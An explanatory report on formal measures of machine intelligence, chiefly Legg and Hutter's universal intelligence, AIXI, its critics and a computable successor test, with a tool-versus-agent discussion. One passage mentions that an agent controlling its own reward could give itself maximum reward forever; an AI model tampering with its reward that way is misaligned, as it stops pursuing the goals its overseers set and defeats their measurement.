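# Formal measures of machine intelligence and the difference between an agent and a tool

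## Agents, environments and the systems in dispute

A formal measure of machine intelligence is a mathematical rule that scores how well a system copes with problems. The best known comes from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, computer scientists who began the work at IDSIA, an AI research institute in Switzerland. Their measure adds up the reward a system can expect across all computable environments, giving more weight to simpler ones. Their plain-English definition of intelligence, which the measure formalizes, is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They kept this definition broad, with no mention of consciousness, understanding or any particular kind of body, because they hoped to compare humans, dogs, flies, robots and chat-bots on one scale. But the definition also covers systems that few people would call intelligent, such as thermostats, and it classes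 all of them as agents.

### Where the definition came from

Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence appeared in April 2006 in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2006), which quoted six definitions from psychology and extracted what they had in common. Fourteen months later, *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) listed some 70: 18 from dictionaries, encyclopedias and groups of experts, 35 from individual psychologists and 18 from AI researchers, including Legg and Hutter themselves. They found three recurring features. Intelligence belongs to an individual agent that interacts with an environment, it is related to success at some goal, and it depends on how well the agent adapts to different goals and environments. Together, these features give the 2006 definition. Because the definition came first, the collection is better evidence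 that it is mainstream than of how Legg and Hutter arrived at it.

The list is fairly good evidence, with some stretching. Many of the entries name abilities such as reasoning, planning and abstract thought, which the sentence does not mention. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007), the fullest statement of the theory, treats intelligence as the effect of whichever of these abilities a system has. Other entries are harder to treat this way. The psychologist James Drever wrote in 1952 that intelligence is present, at its lowest, where an individual "is aware, however dimly, of the relevance of his behaviour to an objective". Legg and Hutter count Drever's definition as support because it mentions objectives and new situations, but their formula leaves out awareness, which would have settled whether a thermostat is intelligent.

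Chen (2026) complains in *On the universal definition of intelligence* that there is still no agreed definition of intelligence. Chen judges the candidates using criteria from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who held that an exact replacement for an everyday concept is more or less satisfactory rather than right or wrong. The replacement should resemble the old concept and be exact, fruitful and simple, but it can resemble the old concept less closely if it does better on the other criteria. For example, the everyday word "fish" once included whales and seals, and zoology benefited from adopting a narrower concept. So our surprise alone does not refute a measure that gives a plant a respectable score, but its defenders do need to explain what we gain from the exact concept.

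### The interaction loop

In Legg and Hutter's framework, an agent and an environment take turns, starting with the environment. The environment sends a perception, which consists of an observation ($o$) that carries information and a reward ($r$), a number between 0 and 1 that indicates how well the agent is doing. The agent responds with an action ($a$). The exchange runs $o_1 r_1 a_1 o_2 r_2 a_2 \dots$, and everything exchanged up to a given moment is called the history.

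Legg and Hutter use reward to set the agent's goal because it lets the tester change the goal without using language. If the designer built the goal into the agent, each agent would have only one goal. If the tester explained the goal in words, nothing without language, such as a dog, could take the test. An animal trainer uses reward in the same way. The dog always works for treats, but the trainer can attach the treat to any trick. Likewise, the agent's task is always to collect reward, and the environment determines what earns it.

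Legg and Hutter's framework puts the goal outside the agent. They acknowledge that reward is, strictly speaking, an interpretation of the environment's state, and that a more accurate scheme would have a third component, a goal system separate from both agent and environment. For convenience, they include the goal system in the environment. They do not put it in the agent, because an agent that controlled its own reward could give itself the maximum forever. An "agent" in this framework therefore need not have a goal of its own in any sense that a psychologist would recognise.

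"Universal Intelligence: A Definition of Machine Intelligence" uses the Two Coins Game as an example. In each round someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and before they settle the player guesses whether 0, 1 or 2 heads will show. The player wins both coins, worth one dollar, if the guess is right and nothing otherwise. The player is the agent, the guess is the action, the number of heads is the observation, and the winnings are the reward. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time, and no heads and two heads each come up a quarter of the time. Always guessing 1 therefore earns an average of 50 cents a round, compared with 25 cents for always guessing 0 or 2.

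Suppose the coins are biased and each lands heads with probability $p$. Two heads then come up with probability $p^2$ and exactly one with probability $2p(1-p)$, so 2 becomes the best guess once $p$ passes two thirds. A player who keeps count will discover this after a number of rounds, unlike one who always guesses 1, which is the best strategy on average when the coins are fair.

A policy is the rule that gives the agent's next action, or the probabilities of its possible actions, for every history. Legg and Hutter write it as $\pi$, so that $\pi(a_k \mid o_1 r_1 a_1 \dots o_k r_k)$ is the probability of action $a_k$ after the history to the right of the bar. For the player who always guesses 1, this probability is 1 when $a_k = 1$ and 0 otherwise. The environment, written $\mu$, is a rule of the same kind for the next observation and reward. The printed formula for the Two Coins Game contains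 a slip: it gives each of the two wrong results the whole probability of a wrong guess, so the values add up to more than 1. Corrected, for fair coins and any round with a guess to mark, it reads:

$$\mu(o_k r_k \mid o_1 r_1 a_1 \dots a_{k-1}) = \begin{cases} \tfrac{1}{2} & \text{if } o_k = 1 \text{ and } r_k \text{ fits the guess,} \\ \tfrac{1}{4} & \text{if } o_k \in \{0, 2\} \text{ and } r_k \text{ fits the guess,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

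Here $r_k$ "fits the guess" if it is 1 when $o_k = a_{k-1}$ and 0 when they differ.

Neither rule specifies a mechanism. Legg and Hutter write that the policy "could be anything", such as a program that prints the digits of a number, a function that no computer can calculate, or a person pushing buttons. Two systems that respond identically to every history are mathematically the same agent, however different they are inside. Each round of the Two Coins Game can go nine ways (three guesses times three results), so there are about 3.5 billion possible histories after ten rounds. A table with one row for every history up to that length could reproduce ten rounds of play by any player, including the one who learns.

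### Kolmogorov complexity and the reference machine

Success in one game is not enough for a high score, because Legg and Hutter's definition covers a wide range of environments. They illustrate this with the match between Garry Kasparov and IBM's chess computer Deep Blue. If the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it. To make the range as wide as they reasonably can, Legg and Hutter include every computable environment, meaning every one whose probabilities a computer could in principle work out. There are infinitely many of these, and they cannot all have an equal share of a finite total, so some have to count for more than others. Legg and Hutter give more weight to the simple ones, which requires an exact definition of simplicity.

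They take it from the theory of computation. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that prints the string and stops:

$$K(x) = \min \{\, \ell(p) : U(p) = x \,\}$$

Here $x$ is the string, $p$ a program, $\ell(p)$ its length and $U$ the computer that runs it. A string of a trillion zeros would fill a large disk, but its complexity is tiny because a one-line program can print it by repeating "0" a trillion times. A string of a trillion coin flips, written as zeros and ones, almost certainly has no pattern to exploit, so the shortest program that prints it has to contain more or less the whole string.

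Most strings are irregular in this way. There are $2^n$ strings of $n$ bits but fewer than $2^{n-10}$ programs shorter than $n-10$ bits, and each program prints at most one string, so fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits. The same measure applies to environments, because a program can describe an environment's probabilities. A short program can describe the Two Coins Game, but chess needs a longer one.

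The computer $U$ in the formula is the reference machine. It has to be universal, meaning that it can imitate any other computer when given a suitable program. The choice of machine matters because a program that is short in one machine's language may be long in another's, but the effect is bounded. If a program of $q$ bits makes a second machine imitate the first, then a string's complexity on the second machine can exceed its complexity on the first by at most $q$ bits, and $q$ is the same for every string. The difference is negligible for a trillion coin flips, but it may not be for very short programs, and Legg and Hutter acknowledge that changing the reference machine can change the relative scores of two agents. They also acknowledge that no computer can calculate $K$ in general, so anyone who uses it has to approximate it.

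### Six systems

The arguments about these measures turn on what they imply for particular systems. Six are enough to bring out most of the disagreements.

- A thermostat compares the temperature of a room with a setting and switches the heating on or off. It has one sensor, one switch and no memory of what it did before.
- A plant bends toward light, grows roots toward water and flowers in the right season. It manages this without a nervous system.
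- A chess program such as Deep Blue finds moves that can beat the best human players. It does nothing else.
- A giant look-up table holds a prepared response for every possible history and does no work beyond finding the right row. The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), used such a machine to challenge the Turing test, in which a judge converses by teletype with a person and a machine.
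- A planner that only prints its advice works out which action would best serve a given aim and displays the result. A person then decides what to do with it.
- The same planner wired to act makes the identical calculation and then carries out the winning action. Nobody has to approve it.

### Two questions that can come apart

How intelligent each of these systems is and whether it is an agent are separate questions, and the formal framework addresses only the first. All six systems are agents by its definition, so its use of the word cannot help decide which of them are agents in a fuller sense.

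Researchers disagree about what the fuller sense of "agent" requires, and some have proposed formal tests that infer agency from behaviour. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) contrasts the view that agents must act on beliefs and desires with the view that a robot can pursue complex goals in a room without having beliefs like a person's. *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) describes another account, in which an agent must be distinct from its surroundings, initiate its own actions and follow goals. The thin sense of "agent" in Legg and Hutter's mathematics has none of these requirements.

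A thermostat might be an example of agency with hardly any intelligence. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, claimed that even thermostats "can be said to have beliefs". He held that ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps us predict, understand or repair the machine. He thought such ascriptions were most straightforward for thermostats and most useful for systems whose workings we hardly know. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) disagrees, arguing that a thermostat merely reacts, whereas agency requires behaviour organised around an aim, under constraints and open to revision. One can accept McCarthy's view that a thermostat believes the room is too cold and still think it has almost no intelligence.

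A thermostat's score depends partly on its environment. One of Legg and Hutter's example sets of perceptions consists of "cold" with reward 0, "warm" with reward 1 and "hot" with reward 0.3. A thermostat connected to a heater would score very well in an environment like that.

Measuring a plant's intelligence is difficult because it requires deciding what counts as success. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) notes that plants make up most of the Earth's biomass, and that the longest-surviving lineages have lacked general intelligence. Using survival as the reward would give strange scores. Legg and Hutter remark that, by a standard of survival or offspring, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) instead starts from a definition of intelligence attributed to William James, a fixed goal with variable means of achieving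 it, and finds this kind of flexible problem-solving throughout biology. The two approaches could therefore lead to different conclusions about a plant's intelligence from the same facts about its growth.

Block's table raises a different problem, because nobody disputes how it behaves. Block maintained that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour, so a machine could converse as well as a person and still lack intelligence. His functionalist opponents replied that inner differences which never affect actual or potential behaviour are irrelevant to intelligence. People could argue in a similar way about whether the table is an agent, but they need not reach the same conclusion. Someone might judge intelligence by performance alone and still want to examine how a system works internally before calling it an agent.

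Route-finding software is the opposite case from the thermostat. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, wrote that Google Maps is far more intelligent than he is at planning routes but is "not an agent". He called it a tool because it scores the possible routes, shows the best one and leaves the user to decide whether to follow it. He also classed the chess program Rybka as a tool. On his account, a tool and an agent can both start by calculating which action would maximise some quantity given the data. The tool then summarises the calculation for the user, while the agent executes the action.

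The two planners on the list make the same calculation, but the formal framework makes it hard to call them equally intelligent and only one of them an agent. It counts every output as an action, including a printed line of advice. If a user follows each piece of advice exactly, the world beyond the user receives the same actions from both planners. If the user ignores the advice, the printing planner may earn no reward, even though its calculation was just as good.

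## Legg and Hutter: reward summed over all computable environments

Legg and Hutter define an agent's universal intelligence, $\Upsilon$ (capital upsilon), as its weighted total of reward across all computable environments.

### Reward within one environment

Adding up reward over time means deciding how much weight to give later reward. Legg and Hutter compare two agents. One quickly learns to earn 0.9 in every cycle (one exchange of perception and action). The other explores for 80 cycles, earning 0.2 on average, and then earns 1 in every cycle. After 100 cycles the first agent has 90 and the explorer has 36. The explorer catches up at cycle 640 and leads after that, so the choice between them depends on how long one is prepared to wait.

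In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn from reward, researchers usually settle this by discounting. They multiply the reward in cycle $i$ by $\gamma^i$, where $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1:

$$V_\mu^\pi(\gamma) = \frac{1}{\Gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{\infty}\gamma^i r_i\right), \qquad \Gamma = \sum_{i=1}^{\infty}\gamma^i$$

Here $V_\mu^\pi$ is the value of policy $\pi$ in environment $\mu$. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over all histories the policy and environment might produce, and dividing by $\Gamma$ keeps the result between 0 and 1.

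The trouble is that $\gamma$ can decide the winner. If $\gamma$ is 0.95, everything after cycle 80 carries less than 2% of the weight, and the steady agent beats the explorer by 0.9 to 0.21. If $\gamma$ is 0.999, the explorer wins by 0.94 to 0.9. Legg and Hutter point out that any fixed horizon is too short for some task: looking five moves ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess. They wanted a single definition of intelligence, with no dial to set. They considered a discount of $1/i^2$, under which an agent looks ahead in proportion to its age, much as people rarely plan for longer than they have already lived. In the end they chose something simpler and admitted only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1:

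$$V_\mu^\pi = \mathbb{E}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{\infty} r_i\right) \le 1$$

The cap replaces both functions of discounting: it keeps the sum finite, and it leaves the environment's own reward schedule to fix how much early success is worth. The Two Coins Game can pay a dollar a round forever, so it would have to be modified to qualify. One version gives a reward of half a unit for a correct first guess, a quarter for a correct second guess, and so on. With fair coins, a player who always guesses 1 has a value of 0.5. If the coins are biased, a player who needs ten rounds to notice does so only after 99.9% of the available reward is gone. Another version, which gives a thousandth of a unit per correct guess for a thousand rounds, penalizes slow learners much less. Both versions belong to Legg and Hutter's set, so how much the measure favors fast learners still depends on the weight each reward schedule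 receives.

### Which environments count

Legg and Hutter include only computable environments because most mathematically possible ones have little structure that an agent could learn and no finite description, so no computer could run them. Computable environments can still involve chance. A typical infinite sequence of coin flips is not computable, but a short program can specify that heads has a probability of one half.

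The real world might not be computable, in which case the set would leave out the environment we care about most. Legg and Hutter reply that no known law of physics is incomputable in their sense, including those of quantum theory and chaotic systems. If someone found an exception, they think it might be possible to rebuild the definition on a stronger model of computation. Even without that, a computable approximation to our universe would be very accurate, so an agent that did well across computable environments would probably do well in the real one too.

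### Why simpler environments weigh more

Legg and Hutter base their weights on Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis consistent with the data. Intelligence tests often ask for the next number in a sequence such as 2, 4, 6, 8. The expected answer is 10, but the polynomial $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also produces the first four numbers, and its next value is 58. Since examiners mark 10 as correct, Legg and Hutter conclude that using Occam's razor well is part of intelligence, and that a measure should reward it on average.

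Occam's razor can fail in a single case. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, a questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each. Saying yes wins the note, and by the 13th round any sensible player says yes every time. In that round, however, the questioner shoots anyone who says yes. A player not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might say no and survive. Legg and Hutter still regard yes as the intelligent answer, and their weighting supports this, because the game without the gun has a shorter description than the same game with a gun in round 13 and so counts for more in the total.

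The weight of an environment is $2^{-K(\mu)}$, where $K(\mu)$ is its Kolmogorov complexity, so each extra bit in the shortest description halves the weight. On the type of reference machine they use, no program is the beginning of another program, which guarantees that all the weights together come to no more than 1. With $E$ as the set of computable environments that respect the cap, universal intelligence is:

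$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

In their 2006 paper, Legg and Hutter rewrite the sum as the agent's value in a single mixture of environments, which they call $\xi$. This amounts to drawing an environment $\mu$ at random with probability $2^{-K(\mu)}$ and not telling the agent which one was drawn. An agent's universal intelligence is the reward it can expect under this draw.

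Some readers accept the general idea but not the weights. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to relate intelligence to decision-making across many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The number sequence does little to answer this objection, because it shows that examiners share a preference for simple patterns, which is no evidence that the world tends to be simple. A more modest defence is mathematical. Only finitely many environments have descriptions below any given length, and an infinite list of weights with a finite total must shrink towards zero, so very complex environments must end up with very little weight under any scheme. This does not show that the weight should halve with each extra bit, or which environments should get the most weight.

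### Complexity is not difficulty

Legg and Hutter consider a problem difficult if its simplest good solution is complex. A complex environment is therefore not necessarily difficult, even though psychologists often describe intelligence as the ability to deal with complexity. Legg and Hutter give the example of an environment with a rich web of relations between actions and observations that always pays the maximum reward, whatever the agent does. Its description is very long, but no environment could be easier, because doing nothing is as good as any other policy.

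A simple environment can also be hard. A short program can multiply two large prime numbers, display the product and reward the agent only for giving the factors. No known method finds them quickly.

Legg and Hutter weight each environment by its own complexity rather than the complexity of its solution. An agent uses Occam's razor to choose between hypotheses about its environment, and each hypothesis models the whole environment, including parts that have no bearing on reward. The weights therefore have to depend on the environment's complexity to reward good use of the razor. In any case, the environment that always gives reward does not change the ranking, because it adds the same amount to every agent's score.

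### A toy case

The example below uses three environments instead of infinitely many to make the arithmetic easier to follow. It was invented for this report, and its code lengths are arbitrary.

In the "up" game, the agent chooses "up" or "down" each round and earns reward for "up". The game takes 2 bits to describe, so its weight is 1/4. In the alternation game, the agent earns reward whenever its choice differs from the one before. This game takes 3 bits, so its weight is 1/8. The third environment, chess, takes 5 bits and has a weight of 1/32. Perfect play earns a total reward of 1 in each environment.

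| Policy | "Up" game (1/4) | Alternation (1/8) | Chess (1/32) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "up" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.1875 |
| Learner | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.3375 |
| Chess specialist | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.031 |
| Perfect in all three | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.406 |

The chess specialist comes last, well behind an agent that acts at random. If the learner improved from 0.9 to 1 in the two simple games, it would gain 0.0375, which is more than chess can add to any agent's score. The policy that always chooses "up" beats the random one without learning anything, which matters for thermostats and plants. It does so because the reference machine happens to give the "up" game a shorter code than a "down" game, and a policy that always chose "down" would score 0.

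### The ranking of sample agents

Legg and Hutter try their formula on a series of agents whose ranking by intelligence seems obvious. The first acts at random. They expect it to score lower than any agent that isn't trying to do badly, because it doesn't exploit even simple regularities. Their argument describes what typically happens, but in the toy case the "down" policy scores lower than the random agent even though it isn't trying to do badly.

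The lowest-scoring agent is one that minimises its reward. Leike and Hutter (2015) observe in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that scoring very low is as hard as scoring very high, since inverting the rewards turns one task into the other. They suggest it is natural to choose weights that give the random agent a score of 1/2.

Deep Blue earns a very high value in chess, but chess has a small weight and the program does nothing useful elsewhere. Legg and Hutter conclude that its universal intelligence is very low. They rank it below the next agent on their list but don't say whether it scores higher than the random agent.

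The next agent is a simple learner. For every pair of observation and action, it keeps statistics on the reward that followed. Nine times out of ten it takes the action with the best record for the current observation, and otherwise it acts at random. Legg and Hutter argue that almost every environment has some structure that this agent can exploit, so it should outrank both Deep Blue and the random agent.

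Legg and Hutter illustrate a weakness of the table learner with an alternation game like the one in the toy case. In cycle $k$ the environment gives a reward of $2^{-k}$ if the agent's last two actions differed, and it sends no observations. The table learner cannot learn to alternate because its table does not record its previous action. A learner that keeps statistics on the last two actions, observations and rewards can learn to alternate, and it can also learn any regularity that the table learner can, so Legg and Hutter rank it higher.

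Both learners choose the action they estimate will bring the most reward in the next cycle, so they do badly in an environment modelled on a playground slide. In cycle $k$, resting at the bottom gives a reward of $2^{-k-4}$ and climbing gives nothing. An agent at the top slides down in the next cycle whatever it does, and sliding in cycle $k$ gives $2^{-k}$. Climbing therefore forgoes the reward for resting but brings one eight times as large a cycle later. The two learners stay at the bottom except when a random move sends them up. A learner that maximises its estimate of the total reward over the next two cycles will climb, so Legg and Hutter rank it above the other two.

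None of these rankings is a theorem. Legg and Hutter support them with phrases such as "almost all" and "in general", but in their own slide environment a random agent beats a table learner that has settled on resting. The random agent climbs half the time when it is at the bottom and earns about two thirds of the best possible total, while the table learner climbs only one time in twenty and earns about a quarter. The table learner may still have the higher weighted total, but nobody has proved this by showing that it wins in nearly every environment. The argument for ranking two-step memory above one-step memory has a similar gap, because a bigger table takes longer to fill and the agent with more memory may be slower to learn the simplest patterns.

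Legg and Hutter admit that agents become harder to compare as they become more complex. They do not say where humans would rank. People should do well in very simple environments, but much of the human brain is specialised for human senses, and Legg and Hutter wonder whether some machine learning algorithms might compare quite well with humans.

### AIXI at the top

AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter had defined several years earlier, has the highest score. It starts by giving every computable environment $\mu$ the weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$. After each perception, it multiplies each environment's weight by the probability of that perception in that environment, which eliminates environments where the perception was impossible. It then considers every possible future and takes the action with the highest expected total reward under the current weights.

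In the toy case, an agent of this kind would first choose "up". If it received a reward, it would know it was in the "up" game and keep choosing "up". If it received no reward and there was no chessboard, it would start alternating. It would have lost nothing by starting with "up", because the first choice in the alternation game cannot earn a reward. With unlimited computing power for the chess, it would score the full 0.406.

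AIXI's place at the top is the only exact result in the ranking, and Legg and Hutter write that it "can be easily proven". The proof is short because $\Upsilon$ is an agent's expected reward in the mixture $\xi$, and AIXI is defined as the agent that maximises that reward. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) states the equivalence formally and calls the result "not surprising" for this reason. Legg and Hutter say they derived their measure from an ordering of agents that Hutter had constructed to reflect the equations for AIXI. AIXI's top score is therefore not independent evidence that AIXI is intelligent or that $\Upsilon$ measures intelligence.

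For independent support, Legg and Hutter cite other proofs that AIXI is optimal. One shows that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in some. But Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal across all computable environments. If a rival beats a policy in some environment, the two must act differently after some history. There is a computable environment that reproduces that history, then gives full reward forever if the agent acts as the original policy does and no reward otherwise. The rival does worse than the original policy there, so it does not do at least as well in every environment.

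Legg and Hutter also cite a proof that AIXI converges to the best possible performance wherever a general agent can. The result holds for many narrower classes of problem, but Leike and Hutter note that it does not apply to the class of all computable environments. That class includes environments where the first move determines all later rewards, so no agent can learn from a mistake on that move. They conclude that AIXI has no remaining optimality result that is both non-trivial and independent of the reference machine.

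An agent with the highest average score across all environments can also do poorly in a particular one. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) says nobody would want to ride in a self-driving car operated by AIXI, because agents that start with knowledge of conditions on Earth do better here. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Legg and Hutter, says such comparisons need care. AIXI is a learning algorithm, so it should be compared with a training method. To compare it with a trained model, one should give AIXI the same training data. A specialised method might still do better on a narrow set of tasks, but AIXI must eventually outperform it as the set becomes broader.

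### What speaks for the measure

Legg and Hutter argue for their measure largely by comparing it with the alternatives. The Turing test gives only a pass or a fail, and the result depends on the judges. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) mentions a human who failed a version of the test because a judge thought nobody could know so much about Shakespeare. An IQ score compares a person with other people, which is little use for machines that may differ from one another by orders of magnitude. IQ tests also assume that the test-taker is not a collection of special-purpose programs for answering IQ questions. A machine built that way could earn a respectable score and be nearly useless at anything else.

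Universal intelligence needs no judges or reference population. Its weights come from the theory of computation, where all the models proposed so far have turned out to be equally powerful, rather than from what one culture or species values. It also measures intelligence by degree, with a trivial learner and AIXI on the same scale, so nobody has to decide where intelligence begins.

Genewein and colleagues rely on this last feature. They describe a continuum of intelligence with AIXI as its endpoint, which lets them discuss human-level AI and superintelligence without drawing a sharp line between them. They add that their use of the score is "not literal". They also say that anyone who finds the set of all computable tasks too broad could give more weight to tasks of human interest, though restricting the set to those tasks would invalidate many of AIXI's guarantees. Legg and Hutter had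 suggested something similar in 2007, which was to measure an environment's complexity relative to background knowledge such as Wikipedia, so that environments that are easy to describe to someone who knows our world gain weight.

*Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) raises a more basic objection, that adding up performance in different environments assumes we can meaningfully compare it. Psychologists have a related dispute about whether human intelligence is one ability or several. Those who favour a single general factor can point out that people who do well on one kind of mental task tend to do well on others. Deep Blue shows that machines need not follow this pattern, so Legg and Hutter have to stipulate how much performance in each environment counts relative to the others. In the toy case, playing chess perfectly counts an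 eighth as much as playing the "up" game perfectly.

A pluralist could refuse to weight the environments and keep an agent's value in each one separate. But Leike and Hutter showed that every policy is Pareto optimal, so without weights no agent ranks above any other, and AIXI ranks no higher than an agent that picks its actions by flipping a coin.

### No Free Lunch

David Wolpert and William Macready's No Free Lunch theorem implies that all search methods perform equally well on average when every possible problem counts equally. Bruce Edmonds, among others, has argued that this makes universal intelligence impossible. Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem does not apply to their measure, because it gives environments different weights.

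The reply is correct. Suppose an agent has seen three zeros and has to predict the next digit. If all four-digit sequences are equally likely, 0 and 1 are equally good guesses, and no method of prediction beats any other. If simpler sequences are more likely, 0 is the better guess. But the advantage of learning over guessing then comes from the preference for simplicity, so anyone who rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the weights can also reject the ranking.

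Legg and Hutter say that some other theorem of this kind might limit the scores of computable agents, though they know of none. They add that if such a limit existed and humans exceeded it, this would prove that something incomputable in humans makes a practical difference.

### Block's table and Searle's room

Legg and Hutter accept that Block's objection, that a look-up table could converse as well as a person, applies to any test based on behaviour alone, including their own. They reply that they are interested in what works. They "simply do not care whether the agent is efficient" or uses an absurdly large table, as long as it succeeds in a wide range of environments.

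Block's machine is a weak counterexample to universal intelligence because it can only hold conversations and, like Deep Blue, would do badly in almost every other environment. The objection requires a table that covers all environments, and Leike and Hutter proved that one exists for a version of the measure that uses discounting. The table lists AIXI's action for every possible history of the first $k$ steps, then repeats one fixed action forever. It earns what AIXI earns up to step $k$, so the two scores can differ only by the share of the discount weight that falls on later steps. A large enough $k$ brings the table's score as close to AIXI's as desired.

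With $\gamma$ at 0.95, 90 steps are enough to come within 0.01 of AIXI. If there are four possible perceptions in each cycle, the table needs about $10^{54}$ rows, more than the number of atoms in the Earth. There is also no general method for filling it in, because AIXI's choices are incomputable. But Block's argument requires only that such a machine be possible, and a table of this kind is finite.

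The same holds for Legg and Hutter's original version with capped rewards. In each environment, the reward that AIXI has yet to collect after step $k$ approaches zero as $k$ grows, and so does the weighted total of this remaining reward across all environments. However, there is no simple formula for how large the table must be.

This test supports Legg and Hutter's reply only in part. The table does collect nearly all the reward that any agent could, so someone who cares only about reward has no reason to rate it lower. But they also credit such a machine with "an amazing ability to solve a huge range of problems". The 90-step table has that ability for 90 steps, then repeats itself whatever happens and loses at most 0.01 by doing so. Legg and Hutter's definition grew out of the idea that intelligence deals with situations nobody could fully anticipate, but whoever filled in the table would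 have had to anticipate every one of them. A high score is therefore good evidence that an agent succeeds over the period that matters for the reward, but not that it could go on learning.

One remedy, which David Dowe proposed for the Turing test, is to require that the machine have a compressed representation of its subject. That would exclude the table, but it would require looking inside the agent, and Legg and Hutter want a definition that doesn't depend on the agent's internals.

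John Searle's Chinese room is a similar challenge about understanding. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers Chinese questions by following a rule book. From outside, the answers look like those of a fluent speaker, but Searle holds that nothing in the room understands Chinese. Legg and Hutter reply that if understanding makes a measurable difference to performance in some well-defined situation, then $\Upsilon$ already accounts for it, because it covers all such situations. If understanding makes no such difference, they say it is of no practical concern, and they are not sure how one would define it. They treat consciousness, emotion and free will the same way, and stress that they are not denying that any of these exist.

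This is a reasonable position for people trying to build powerful machines, but it does not refute Searle. He could grant that the room scores as well as a fluent speaker and still deny that it understands anything.

### A definition and not yet a test

No computer can calculate $\Upsilon$, because the formula requires the Kolmogorov complexity of every environment. Legg and Hutter consider this a drawback for measuring real systems, but not a fault in the definition.

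Legg and Hutter defend the distinction between defining intelligence and testing for it with an analogy to randomness. Mathematicians call an infinite sequence random if it has no significant regularity or, equivalently, if nobody can compress it significantly. We cannot check a sequence for every possible regularity, so in practice people run a batch of statistical tests. If we redefined "random" as "passes these tests", someone could construct a perfectly regular sequence that passed, and we would have to call it random. Legg and Hutter conclude that we should keep the strong definition and look for better tests. Similarly, someone could design a machine to answer IQ questions, and a definition of intelligence that goes beyond any particular set of tests gives us grounds for calling that cheating.

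The analogy is a good argument for separating definitions from tests. It gives less support to Legg and Hutter's definition, because the choice of reference machine can change how two agents rank but not whether an infinite sequence is random.

Legg and Hutter also sketch a test. The tester could generate environment programs at random, run the agent in each and weight each result by the program's length. Alternatively, the tester could work upwards from the shortest programs, since these contribute most to the sum, and reset the agent's memory each time so that it could not learn the order of the list. Either way, the tester would have to stop after a finite number of environments and find a computable substitute for $K$.

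## Measures that add difficulty, resources or learning

Some researchers agree with Legg and Hutter that intelligence means doing well at many tasks. But they would measure more than total reward, by also counting how hard the tasks are, what resources the agent uses, or how much help it needs to learn them. The first proposal below came from an attempt to build the test that Legg and Hutter had only sketched.

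### A computable complexity

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, wanted a test that would suit people, animals and machines of any speed, and that a tester could stop at any moment and still get a score. They first needed a computable substitute for Kolmogorov complexity. They chose a measure devised by the computer scientist Leonid Levin, which adds a charge for running time:

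$$Kt(x) = \min_{p \,:\, U(p) = x} \{\, \ell(p) + \log_2 \text{time}(p) \,\}$$

$Kt$ adds a program's length in bits to the base-2 logarithm of its running time, so doubling the running time raises the total as much as adding one bit to the program. Suppose a 40-bit program prints a string in $2^{40}$ steps, and a 60-bit program prints the same string in $2^{10}$ steps. Kolmogorov complexity counts only length, so the first program is better by that measure. But the second program has the lower $Kt$ total, at 60 + 10 = 70 compared with 40 + 40 = 80.

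$Kt$ is computable because it includes running time. If a program has a total of 70, any better one must be shorter than 70 bits and finish within $2^{70}$ steps, so a computer could in principle try every candidate and stop. Kolmogorov complexity sets no limit on running time, so a shorter program that is still running might eventually print the string.

An environment can run forever, so Hernández-Orallo and Dowe count the longest time it takes to respond in any of its first $n$ cycles. This also deals with very slow environments, since Legg and Hutter's weights would favour an environment with a short description even if it took a thousand years to respond to each action. The new measure is computable but often impractical. Even tic-tac-toe takes about 40 rules in a standard language for describing games, and finding its shortest description would be a serious computing problem.

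### Environments that tell agents apart

Under Legg and Hutter's weights, a few very simple environments dominate the score. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe roughly estimate that the 16 or so environments with a complexity of 4 bits or less would carry about 95% of the weight. A genius who was careless with trivial problems would score badly. They therefore average the agent's results over a finite sample of environments, drawn without repeats, which gives complex environments more influence.

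Many simple environments are useless for a test, such as one that always gives the same reward. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe require that, at every point, the agent has at least two courses of action that lead to different total rewards within a set number of steps. A checkers position where every move leads to defeat fails this requirement, but the tester can fix that by giving more points for losing in 45 moves than in 25.

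The requirement still allows traps. An environment could give rewards between 0.9 and 1 forever after one opening move and between 0 and 0.1 forever after another, as long as later moves still affected the reward within each range. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe considered requiring that agents always be able to recover from a mistake, but decided against it because real environments often make recovery impossible.

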